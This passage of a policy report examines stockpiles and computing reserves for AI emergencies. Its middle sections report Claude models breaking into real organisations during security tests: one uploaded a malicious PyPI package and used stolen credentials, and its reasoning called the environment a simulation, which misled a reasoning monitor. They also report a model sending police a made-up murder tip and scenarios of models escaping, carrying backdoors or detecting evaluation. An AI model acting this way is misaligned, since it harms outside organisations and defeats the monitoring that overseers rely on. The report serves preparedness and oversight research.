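Simultaneous demand also makes sharing less useful. Suppose eight equal regions each hold a safety margin above their average need. If their needs were unrelated, a shared margin could be about 65 percent smaller than the eight separate margins combined. Huang and colleagues found that peak ventilator demand across Texas's eight regions had a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean demand always rose and fell together. At that correlation, sharing reduces the margin by only about 14 percent. They also assumed that one in five centrally stored ventilators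 would not be used effectively, so they recommended storing only 12 of the 272 ventilators in a mild-pandemic stockpile centrally. But their model did not allow ventilators to be moved again after their first deployment. Where waves arrive at different times, as they did in 2020, a central reserve is more useful than their result suggests.

Obsolescence raises the yearly cost. If the $1 mask lasted two years instead of five, it would cost 55 cents a year to hold and would have to prevent a loss of $18.33. Computer chips also become obsolete, because newer ones do more work for the same money. Reusable equipment can make a stock last longer, but Walker and colleagues found only one example in the stockpiles they reviewed, an American stockpile where reusable models made up less than 1 percent of the respirator models sampled.

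### Why officials hold too little

Even an official who accepts the calculation has reasons to ignore it. If the chance of an emergency is 3 percent a year, a four-year term has an 89 percent chance of passing without one. The chance of at least one emergency reaches half after about 23 years, and by then the government will have replaced a stock of five-year masks four times. The official must defend this spending every year, while the harm from a shortage falls mostly on patients, health workers and a successor. An official who counts only a tenth of that harm will want each mask to prevent $83 of harm instead of $8.33.

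The National Academies note that public and political support for storing unused goods can fade after an emergency, as it did after H1N1. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, puts the Stockpile's annual funding at $705 million and its contents at $8 billion around 2020. Replacing the contents once would have taken all of that funding for about 11 years.

During an emergency the incentives reverse, because a shortage becomes the more visible failure. Officials then buy too much at high prices, as HHS did with ventilators. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, people show a milder form of this habit, adjusting their next order towards the previous round's demand.

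Public accounts of waste make matters worse when they do not separate bad purchases from unused insurance. The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) puts both in one figure. Defective gowns are a loss in any circumstances, but some unused gowns are the normal result of preparing for a worse outcome. (Britain also paid far too much for many of its unused goods, so the criticism is not simply unfair.)

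The National Academies would give state and local officials more responsibility for stocks, partly because those officials would then lobby for replacements. That might help, though states have let their own reserves lapse too. Regular tests would at least reveal such lapses earlier. Britain's plans had never been stress-tested, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

### Flexible capacity

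A stock of masks is useless if the next emergency calls for something else. Suppose a country might need any of ten products, each with an independent 3 percent chance in a given year. The chance that it needs at least one is about 26 percent, so a factory that could make all ten would be nearly nine times as likely to be useful as a stock of one, and could be worth having even if it cost several times as much. EU FAB applies the same idea on a smaller scale by reserving plants for three types of vaccine. Workers trained for several jobs and drugs that can replace one another provide similar flexibility.

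A flexible factory takes longer to provide supplies than a stockpile of masks because it first needs a design, materials, suitable tools and people who know how to make the product. The National Academies point out that carmakers without advance preparation could make only simpler transport ventilators in 2020, although doctors preferred intensive-care models.

Planning can shorten the conversion. A government can choose backup manufacturers in advance and give them the parts lists and suppliers' names, which costs much less than keeping a factory idle. It can also pay for a "warm base", a plant that keeps either its materials or its trained staff ready. Some delay will remain, and a stock of the specific product has to cover it. In the mask example, one month of conversion before output begins to rise adds 240 million masks to the bridging stock and costs $60 million a year.

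## What would run short in an AI crisis?

An AI crisis would probably begin with a shortage of information. Responders would have to work out whether an AI system was involved, what it had done and whether it was still doing it, much as doctors in February 2020 needed tests to learn who was infected. Specialists, trusted replacement systems and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models, mostly specialised chips in data centres) could also run short. The order would depend on the kind of crisis.

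### Five kinds of crisis

An AI crisis here means an event in which an AI system causes or worsens serious harm faster than the usual staff and procedures can handle. Three American publications describe what such events might look like. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the research groups Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and LawAI, presents seven scenarios, including one in which an AI system that guards the power grid is compromised. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, calls for the government to adopt a working definition of an "AI incident" that would cover attacks on AI systems, attacks that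 use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that spread to essential services.

Together, the three publications suggest five kinds of crisis. None ranks the shortages, so the order in the table is inferred from what responders have to do in each scenario.

| Kind of crisis | Scarce in the first hours and days | Scarce in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Knowledge of who has been hit | Security staff; compute for defensive tools |
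| Theft of a model | Warning before the thief has a copy | People who can judge what the stolen model can do |
| Help with biological weapons | Knowledge that an attack has happened | Experts in both AI and biology; tests, masks and drugs |
| Loss of control of a system | Knowledge of where copies are running | Specialists to find and stop them |
| Failure of a model that many services use | A trusted replacement | Compute to run the replacement; specialists to repair the original |

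Cyberattacks are the kind of AI emergency with the most evidence behind them. In September 2025 attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, against 30 organisations. CircleID reports that about 80 to 90 percent of the work ran without direct human control, though only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues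 new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

If the British centre is right, the remedies already exist, but there would probably be too few people to apply them in thousands of organisations in the same week. The closest parallel in 2020 was the shortage of masks, which were simple and worked well, but which everyone needed at once.

Model theft is harder to remedy. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights, so they would put most of the effort into prevention. After a theft, officials would urgently need to know what the stolen model could do. Evaluators can work that out in advance for every powerful model, so test results are one of the few things in this field that a government could stockpile.

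In a biological attack, AI specialists would try to find out whether a model had helped and how the attacker got around its safeguards. Officials and experts told LawAI that people with deep knowledge of both AI and another field, such as biology, are extremely rare. But once a pathogen was spreading, most of the shortages would be the same as in 2020, and the Stockpile would matter more than anything designed for AI emergencies.

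Loss of control is the most disputed case. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that lets an AI system take over its research until nobody understands the experiments, though they concede that their specific takeover scenario is unlikely. They recommend that the government use the first 48 hours to halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring experts together. In a more limited scenario from LawAI, a spying program escapes from a test and copies itself through commercial data centres in the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Responders would need to know how many copies existed before they could say they had stopped it.

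The fifth kind arises when a system fails while people depend on it, like a ventilator failing with a patient attached. In LawAI's grid scenario, several regional operators share one AI system that watches for cyberattacks. It begins to ignore a certain type of intrusion while reporting that all is well. If the operators switch it off, they fall back on separate older systems that cannot coordinate across regions. None of the seven scenarios involves an ordinary breakdown or a company withdrawing a faulty commercial model, though either could leave the same gap without an attacker.

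### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

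One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it had stolen there to get further in. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

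Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Most of the delay came from nobody having looked. Similarly, in February 2020 the CDC's narrow criteria for testing kept the number of known infections low.

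The break-ins were also so rare that spot checks would probably have missed them. They occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one.

Even the full search gave a false negative, missing a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. People would have needed about 770 working years to review them at ten minutes each. Looking for AI misbehaviour at this scale takes a lot of compute and another AI system to read the transcripts. In this case, that system came from the same family of models as the ones under investigation.

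That is a weakness, because a model's output can mislead the system that checks it. Anthropic tried several types of monitor on the recorded incidents. One that read the model's written reasoning after the event missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

### Who can test a suspect model?

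Two government bodies do most of the public testing of advanced models. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, according to LawAI, some of them experts in cybersecurity or biosecurity. They evaluate models' abilities and study jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal).

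The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and has built simulated company networks for models to attack. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and put no defenders on the network, and a set-up error had given the models more initial access than intended.

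Such a test measures what a model can do. In most of the five crises, officials would also need to know what a particular system had done and whether they could safely leave it running, which would take longer to find out. A single run in the Anthropic incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so repeating one could take more than a day. For a suspected backdoor, LawAI would have specialists examine the model's internal workings and try many inputs to find the trigger, but it acknowledges that they might never be sure they had removed the backdoor. Its scenario therefore ends with plans to replace the whole system.

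A quick answer can also be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Six weeks later it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points midway through the PyPI attack and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger evidence that the targets were real hardly changed what the models did until the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames reckless pursuit of the task and a bias towards reading the evidence in whatever way let the models continue.

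The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the trouble was only a misconfigured network, closing the connection would fix it and customers could keep using the models without concern. If the models themselves tend to act recklessly, the company has to retrain them, and anyone running one with access to important systems has reason to worry. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its released models would add protection. In a crisis, officials might have to choose between the two remedies long before six weeks had passed.

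The laboratory that designed the CDC's first test kit also checked its quality, and no other authorised test was available for comparison. AI testing could have the same problem, since the company that made a model usually knows the most about it and controls access to it. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The two were still in talks on 30 July and had signed an agreement by 9 September for an initial eight weeks of work. If they had signed one before the incidents, METR could have started in July.

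CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could also check each other's results if both had access to the model. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that companies gave such access entirely by choice. A year later, Egan and colleagues found that voluntary sharing was already running into difficulties, and they want the government to have a plan ready to make it compulsory. Government testers also make mistakes. During a test by the UK institute, a Claude model that the institute had deliberately connected to the internet took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

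### The false police tip

A much smaller incident shows how long detection can take. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company had set it to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page had no description.

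Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had marked the message as spam and never passed it to investigators, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

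The tip that an AI system sent to the police did little harm, and thousands of tips would probably have attracted attention sooner, but neither side had a good way of catching a single one. The police spam filter stopped it without flagging that it came from an AI system, and Anthropic took more than two months to search the right logs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some on government websites, and reports that all had minimal real-world impact. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

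### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws would have done little to shorten this delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same date.

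These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, and Anthropic learned of the Philadelphia case only after 72 of its 81 days had passed. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the report from 7 October to 1 October, and a 15-day deadline would have changed nothing. A false tip would also probably not count as a critical safety incident. As enacted, the Californian law covers even the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not learn of a theft until someone had used the model to hurt people. The reports also go to state officials, who would then have to warn anyone affected.

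There is no equivalent federal duty. The reporting rules that Wasil and colleagues examined in 2024 came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even those rules did not require a company to report a dangerous ability it noticed outside a formal safety test. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with companies' researchers, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside the companies. These measures would cost little and could bring out worries that employees already have. They would not have uncovered the Philadelphia tip, because no employee knew about it. Finding a tip like that requires someone to search the logs routinely.

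Information must also reach someone with the power to act. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a credible warning but does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can move fast once the right people are convinced. In 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a faulty network product. But Egan and colleagues note that such orders do not bind private companies, which own most of the country's compute and would probably be among the first to detect an AI incident.

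### Where the comparison with a virus is weak

Governments had weeks to react to the pandemic and still reacted too late. The CDC took 49 days to get a working test to its laboratories. An AI incident may be over within hours, and the PyPI package did its damage in about one. Anything a government orders after such an incident begins will miss its first phase, even under a good contract. Some incidents last much longer, though. The January break-in went unnoticed until August, and a backdoor could stay in a system for years.

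Unlike a virus, an attacker can also choose when to strike, and an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. In the grid scenario, the attacker times the backdoor to go off as it invades an American ally, so that officials have to deal with both at once. Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that can recognise when it is being evaluated. Repeating the same test on such a model could give the same false reassurance, so a second laboratory would need different methods as well as different staff.

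The other large difference is that software can be copied, which helps defenders as well as attackers. A thief can send a stolen model around the world in an afternoon, and nobody can recall it. A software fix, a method of detecting an attack or a replacement model can also go to everyone who needs it as soon as one good version exists, so the government does not have to store 300 million of them, as it does with respirators. It must still make sure that the version is good, because a faulty fix would spread just as quickly. A replacement model also needs compute to run on, and every service that lost the original would be looking for that compute at the same time.

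## How could a government get computing power in an AI emergency?

A government can borrow computing power from public laboratories, rent it from cloud companies, or legally require those companies to fill its orders first. The United States borrowed it in 2020, when dozens of organisations gave COVID-19 researchers free time on some of the world's fastest computers. Officials then planned a permanent reserve, which still does not exist. In an AI emergency, renting would probably matter more than borrowing, because companies now own most of the chips that run AI models.

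### What the computers would do

Extra compute could do several jobs in an emergency, and these need different machines. It could run models that find and fix software flaws, give specialists somewhere to examine a suspect model, test patches before anyone installs them, and replace systems that are down or that nobody trusts.

| Job | Machines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Many AI chips for days or weeks | Access to a strong model whose developer permits this work |
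| Examining a suspect model | Fewer chips, cut off from the internet | Keeping the model from being stolen or spreading |
| Testing patches | Mostly ordinary processors running copies of the affected systems | Making the copies realistic |
| Replacing lost capacity | Enough chips to serve every user around the clock | Competition from everyone else who lost the same service |

Some of this work speeds up almost in proportion to the number of chips. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, a first scan left 9.2 million transcripts for a model to review. If one chip took a minute to review each transcript (an invented figure), the review would take more than six days on 1,000 chips and about 15 hours on 10,000. Extra chips speed up patch testing less, because some faults take time to appear. If a faulty patch crashes a system only after two days of running, testers have to wait two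 days however many computers they have.

### The supercomputers of 2020

*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an insider account, describes how the consortium went from an idea to a running project in about two weeks. On 11 and 12 March 2020, IBM and others began discussing how to pool their supercomputers. Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, took the plan to the White House on 17 March. The president announced the consortium on 22 March, and its website opened on 23 March. The first research proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March.

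The founders saved time by skipping contracts. Members agreed, in a short statement of intent, to provide machines and expertise free, at their own risk and without liability to one another. Gil later said they had done it "without exchange of money or contracts" (Route Fifty, 2021).

They also borrowed an application system from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. The system already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. Reviewers judged each COVID-19 proposal on its likely benefit, its feasibility and its need for a supercomputer. A second group of members' representatives then matched it to a machine. Researchers still had to sign an agreement with the laboratory or company that hosted them, but this usually took only a day or two, faster than the founders had expected.

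The Consortium started with over 300 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). By July 2020 it had at least 485 petaflops and more than 65 active projects, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had also joined by then. The Consortium eventually had 43 members and over 600 petaflops of capacity, with more than 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that also runs AI models. By October 2021 it had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects.

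Some of the projects had practical results. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that reduced the infectivity of the live virus, and two of the compounds it found went into clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University simulated airflow through a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation from the FDA. Another team published forecasts of hospital demand for each county in California.

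Even so, Brase and colleagues, who helped run the Consortium, describe its direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". Projects on the basic science of the virus did well because those researchers already knew how to use supercomputers. Projects on patient care did worse because those teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had few links to hospitals. The organisers concluded that they should have contacted the CDC, FEMA and the National Institutes of Health earlier.

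Having no contracts also limited the Consortium to open, publishable research, because there were no agreements on who owned the results. This excluded much of the work that drug companies wanted to do in private. The members never connected their accounting systems either, so the organisers lacked data on how much computing the projects used, which anyone deciding the size of a future reserve would want to know.

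The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that the pandemic projects delayed other researchers' work and put a heavy load on the staff who ran the machines. In an AI emergency, the displaced users might be harder to delay than astronomers or climate scientists.

### A blueprint for a standing reserve

The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve of government, university and company computers that would do their normal work until a crisis. The council wanted to keep the Consortium's speed and add the agreements the Consortium had lacked.

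The idea for a national computing reserve came from the Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can support the military in wartime, and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which does the same with airliners. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, written by the Consortium's leaders in Scientific American, instead compares their proposal to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Ships and aircraft are the better comparison, because oil can be stored for decades while computers lose value every year.

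A programme office would run the reserve, write the criteria for activating it and standing it down, sign agreements with members, and keep a review process ready. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve in a crisis that matched none of the criteria. This option would be useful for AI emergencies, since few people agree on what one would look like. The members would hold an exercise at least once a year.

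The council estimated the cost as $2 million a year for the office, $2 million a year for software linking the members' machines, and extra capacity equal to 20 percent of what an agency invests in computing. For an agency that invests $500 million a year, the bill would be:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Programme office | $2 million |
| Linking software | $2 million |
| Extra capacity (20 percent of $500 million) | $100 million |
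| Total | $104 million |

The extra machines account for 96 percent of the reserve's cost, but the agency would use them for its ordinary research between emergencies. If that research were worth 90 percent of what the machines cost, the reserve's net cost would be $14 million a year. If the chance of needing the machines was 3 percent a year, the reserve would then have to prevent about $470 million of harm in an emergency to justify its cost. If the machines sat idle between emergencies, it would have to prevent about $3.5 billion.

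The 20 percent also compensates the agency for giving up its machines in a crisis, when the reserve would take a much larger share. If the reserve took half of the enlarged system, emergencies would have to fill more than 20 months in every five years before the agency's own researchers lost computing time overall. A smaller percentage might therefore be enough to secure the same promise, although the council says agencies' experience with similar arrangements supports the 20 percent figure.

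The plan only partly fits an AI emergency. The council recognised that open research was too narrow a purpose and wanted the reserve to cover cybersecurity and the protection of infrastructure. Yet it expected users to submit proposals with a plan for making their results, data and code public. This would suit a study of wildfire smoke, but a team that had just found a flaw in power grid software could not wait for a review panel, and would need to keep the flaw secret until the operators had fixed it.

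Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of only seven respondents to the government's request for ideas, warned that the crisis itself might knock out the reserve's computers. A pandemic was unlikely to do this, but attackers could well target data centres. The company also argued that members should not be able to opt out when their machines matched a need, but a statement of intent cannot enforce that condition.

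### Was it ever built?

Nearly five years after the blueprint, the reserve had only a pilot programme office. *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)* (Parashar, July 2022) listed exercises and workshops as the next steps. The office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes it as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid access, inspired by the Strategic National Stockpile. The latest activity on the page is a workshop in March 2025.

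The office's main test was a tabletop exercise on 21 August 2024, in which 20 experts talked through a large spill of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The reserve was "not yet an operational entity" (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*), so the participants mostly discussed what it should be. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* is a short summary that came out in March 2025.

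They did not settle how bad a crisis would have to be to activate it, or whether it should support only research or also help with operations such as planning evacuation routes. They agreed that the main obstacle was legal. Engineers can usually connect two agencies' computers fairly quickly if they give it enough attention. Getting permission for one agency to share its machines or data with another can take months, even in a crisis, and may need an order from the president or a new law.

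The Consortium did in a week what took agencies months because everyone in 2020 was volunteering in an extraordinary situation and the work was open research. Sharing private or secret data needs firmer legal footing. The participants wanted the agreements in place before an emergency, and suggested that the office at least keep a list of the ones that already exist.

The exercise is weak evidence about AI emergencies. Neither scenario involved a cyberattack or a faulty model, the organisers invited no companies, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is not on the list of participating organisations. Only six participants returned the questionnaire on what their agencies could offer.

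An emergency programme could use a newer government system, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), as the Consortium used the National Science Foundation's. Since January 2024, NAIRR has given researchers access to computers and data from partners such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that the foundation was making NAIRR permanent, with an operations centre to coordinate the partners and train users. The centre could probably handle emergency requests too, if the partners agreed in advance to give them priority.

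### Public machines and private ones

The whole Consortium would be small by the standards of today's AI industry. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 67 trillion calculations a second at the high precision scientists use. At that speed, about 9,000 H100s would match the Consortium's 600 petaflops, and a data centre with 100,000 would have 11 times as much. The comparison is rough, because AI models run at lower precision and no machine sustains its peak speed.

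In 2025 companies were already routinely building data centres on that scale, with tens or hundreds of thousands of H100s, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute. The government's largest comparable project is Solstice, which the Energy Department is building with NVIDIA and Oracle. It will have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and the department expected it to open in 2026. The department is also building data centres for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the sum involved at $5 billion.

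Solstice would therefore be an obvious source of computing power in an emergency. But scientists will be using it, so the department would have to decide beforehand whose work to stop.

The gap is much wider for secret work. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, was short of AI chips on its classified network and acquired 28 H100s. Its chief data officer said that, to their knowledge, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing capability on such networks. A job that takes an hour on 100,000 chips would take about five months on those 28.

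Some emergency work would have to be secret. Specialists examining a stolen model would not want to make another copy of it in an ordinary data centre. Intelligence about the thief might also be classified, in which case the building, the network and the staff would all need government approval. Approving a data centre takes far longer than renting one, so the approval has to come before the emergency. Mahmood proposes that the government and private companies build or convert sites with secure capacity equivalent to at least 100,000 H100 chips, perhaps in as little as 18 months. A smaller secure site would be enough for examining a single model, which takes far fewer chips than serving a model to the public.

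### Renting from cloud companies

The blueprint mentions paying commercial cloud companies, but only as a model to explore. These companies would probably have to supply most of the computing power in a large AI emergency, and they sell it in three main ways. Customers who reserve capacity pay for it even when they don't use it. On-demand customers pay only for the time they use, but they get a machine only if one is free. Interruptible capacity is the cheapest of the three because the company can take it back, often with two minutes' warning or less.

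Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and the government wants 10,000 of them. Reserving them all year costs about $263 million, while renting them on demand for a 30-day emergency costs $21.6 million. Even at ten times the usual price, the month costs $216 million, less than a year's reservation. A reservation therefore makes sense only if the government believes that there might be no chips free at any price, or that waiting a few days for them would do serious harm.

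A surge contract could be cheaper than leaving reserved chips idle. The government would pay a cloud company to keep 10,000 chips busy with interruptible work and hand them over within, say, an hour of a request. If interruptible customers pay $1 an hour less per chip than on-demand ones, the company gives up about $88 million a year, and the government would have to cover roughly that amount. It could recover some of the money by running its own less urgent research on the chips.

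Interruptible customers would then be the first to lose service when the government called for computing power. They know this can happen, and much of their work can wait. If the government needed more, on-demand customers would lose service too, and they might include a hospital that runs its scheduling system on those machines. The contract should therefore name the services that the company may not cut off, such as hospitals, utilities and emergency responders. The cloud company knows who its customers are but often does not know what they use the machines for, so it would have to ask them in advance.

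The company could promise the same chips to several buyers, as a vendor could with masks, so the contract should allow audits. The government could also run unannounced drills, requesting a tenth of the capacity and timing the delivery.

Prices are harder to agree in advance for chips than for masks. A price per chip that is fair today will be too high in three years, and the company may have replaced that chip by then. It would be better for the contract to specify what the machines must do, such as run a certain number of copies of a given model at a given speed, and to tie the price to what other customers are paying, with an upper limit.

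The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a working example of a contract with an emergency clause. Airlines commit aircraft to the Pentagon and in return can compete for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. Federal agencies could similarly limit some of their ordinary cloud contracts to companies that commit computing capacity for emergencies. This would cost less than a standing fee but would reduce the number of bidders.

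The supplier might be involved in the emergency. Google, for example, sells cloud services and develops AI models. If investigators examined a Google model on Google's machines, they would depend on Google for the computers, the activity logs and much of the expertise. The government could avoid this by contracting with at least two cloud companies that have no stake in each other's models, and making sure its defensive tools run on each company's machines.

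### Do idle chips age too quickly?

Computers lose value much faster than masks, which is a good reason not to fill a warehouse with chips. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a $200 million stock of chips loses about $59 million of its replacement value in the first year and $100 million in two, before the cost of electricity and staff.

This objection is weaker against the blueprint or a surge contract, because the chips are in constant use and their owner replaces them on the usual schedule. The government pays for a claim on whatever chips the owner has when the emergency comes.

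An old chip also runs a model as fast as it did when it was new. A newer chip would do the same work for less money, but that hardly matters in an emergency if the newer chips are all taken. Agencies could therefore keep some machines for a few years after replacing them, though they would have to pay for space, power and repairs. These machines could test patches or run smaller models, but they might not have enough memory for the largest new ones. Staff would have to switch them on regularly, because a fault in an unused computer can go unnoticed, as it can in a stored ventilator.

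### Using the Defense Production Act

The government can use a priority-rated order to put its requests for cloud services or access to AI models ahead of other customers' requests for the same product, provided the company already sells it. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established and says the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services.

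A priority rating could get results faster from a cloud company than from a mask factory, because the company can free chips within minutes by stopping someone else's work. But a rating cannot increase the supply of chips, just as it could not increase the supply of mask fabric during COVID-19. A civilian agency might also have to wait behind many of the Pentagon's rated orders.

The law is less clear when the government wants something the company does not normally sell. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company can reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that will not accept its usual terms. This could be a problem in a cyber emergency, because developers train models to refuse to break into computer systems, which can also stop a defender from checking whether a flaw is real. A government that asked for a version without those safeguards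 might be asking for a product the company does not normally sell.

That question came up in February 2026, in a dispute unrelated to any emergency. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to ensure within 180 days that all its AI contracts permitted "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

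Rozenshtein thinks the strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein considers the outcome uncertain but thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

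The government would have a weaker case if it demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts have recently been sceptical when agencies claim large powers under vague laws. Forcing a company to train a model to express values the company rejects might also violate its right to free speech, though no court has settled this. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused the request in one case, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

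A company that wanted to fight such an order would probably obey it under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend it. Courts can sometimes do this within days, so the government might get several days of computing power before a judge intervened. That could be enough to respond to a short cyberattack but not to repair a model that the whole country uses.

The dispute over Hegseth's deadline ended with the government rejecting the product it had threatened to requisition. On 27 February President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools (Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California found the Pentagon's measures unlawful and temporarily blocked them (Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026). A ruling reported in Law360's *Anthropic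 Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But a divided appeals court panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Whoever was right, an agency that had built its cyber defences around Claude would have had to stop using it because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance. A standby contract for defensive models therefore needs a second developer as much as a second cloud company. It should also settle in advance which safeguards the developer will lift, for whom and for how long, so that nobody has to argue about this during an attack.

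The government had already used the Act on AI companies in a milder way, to gather information. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models, the results of safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. His order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In January 2024, the companies were about to start reporting their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

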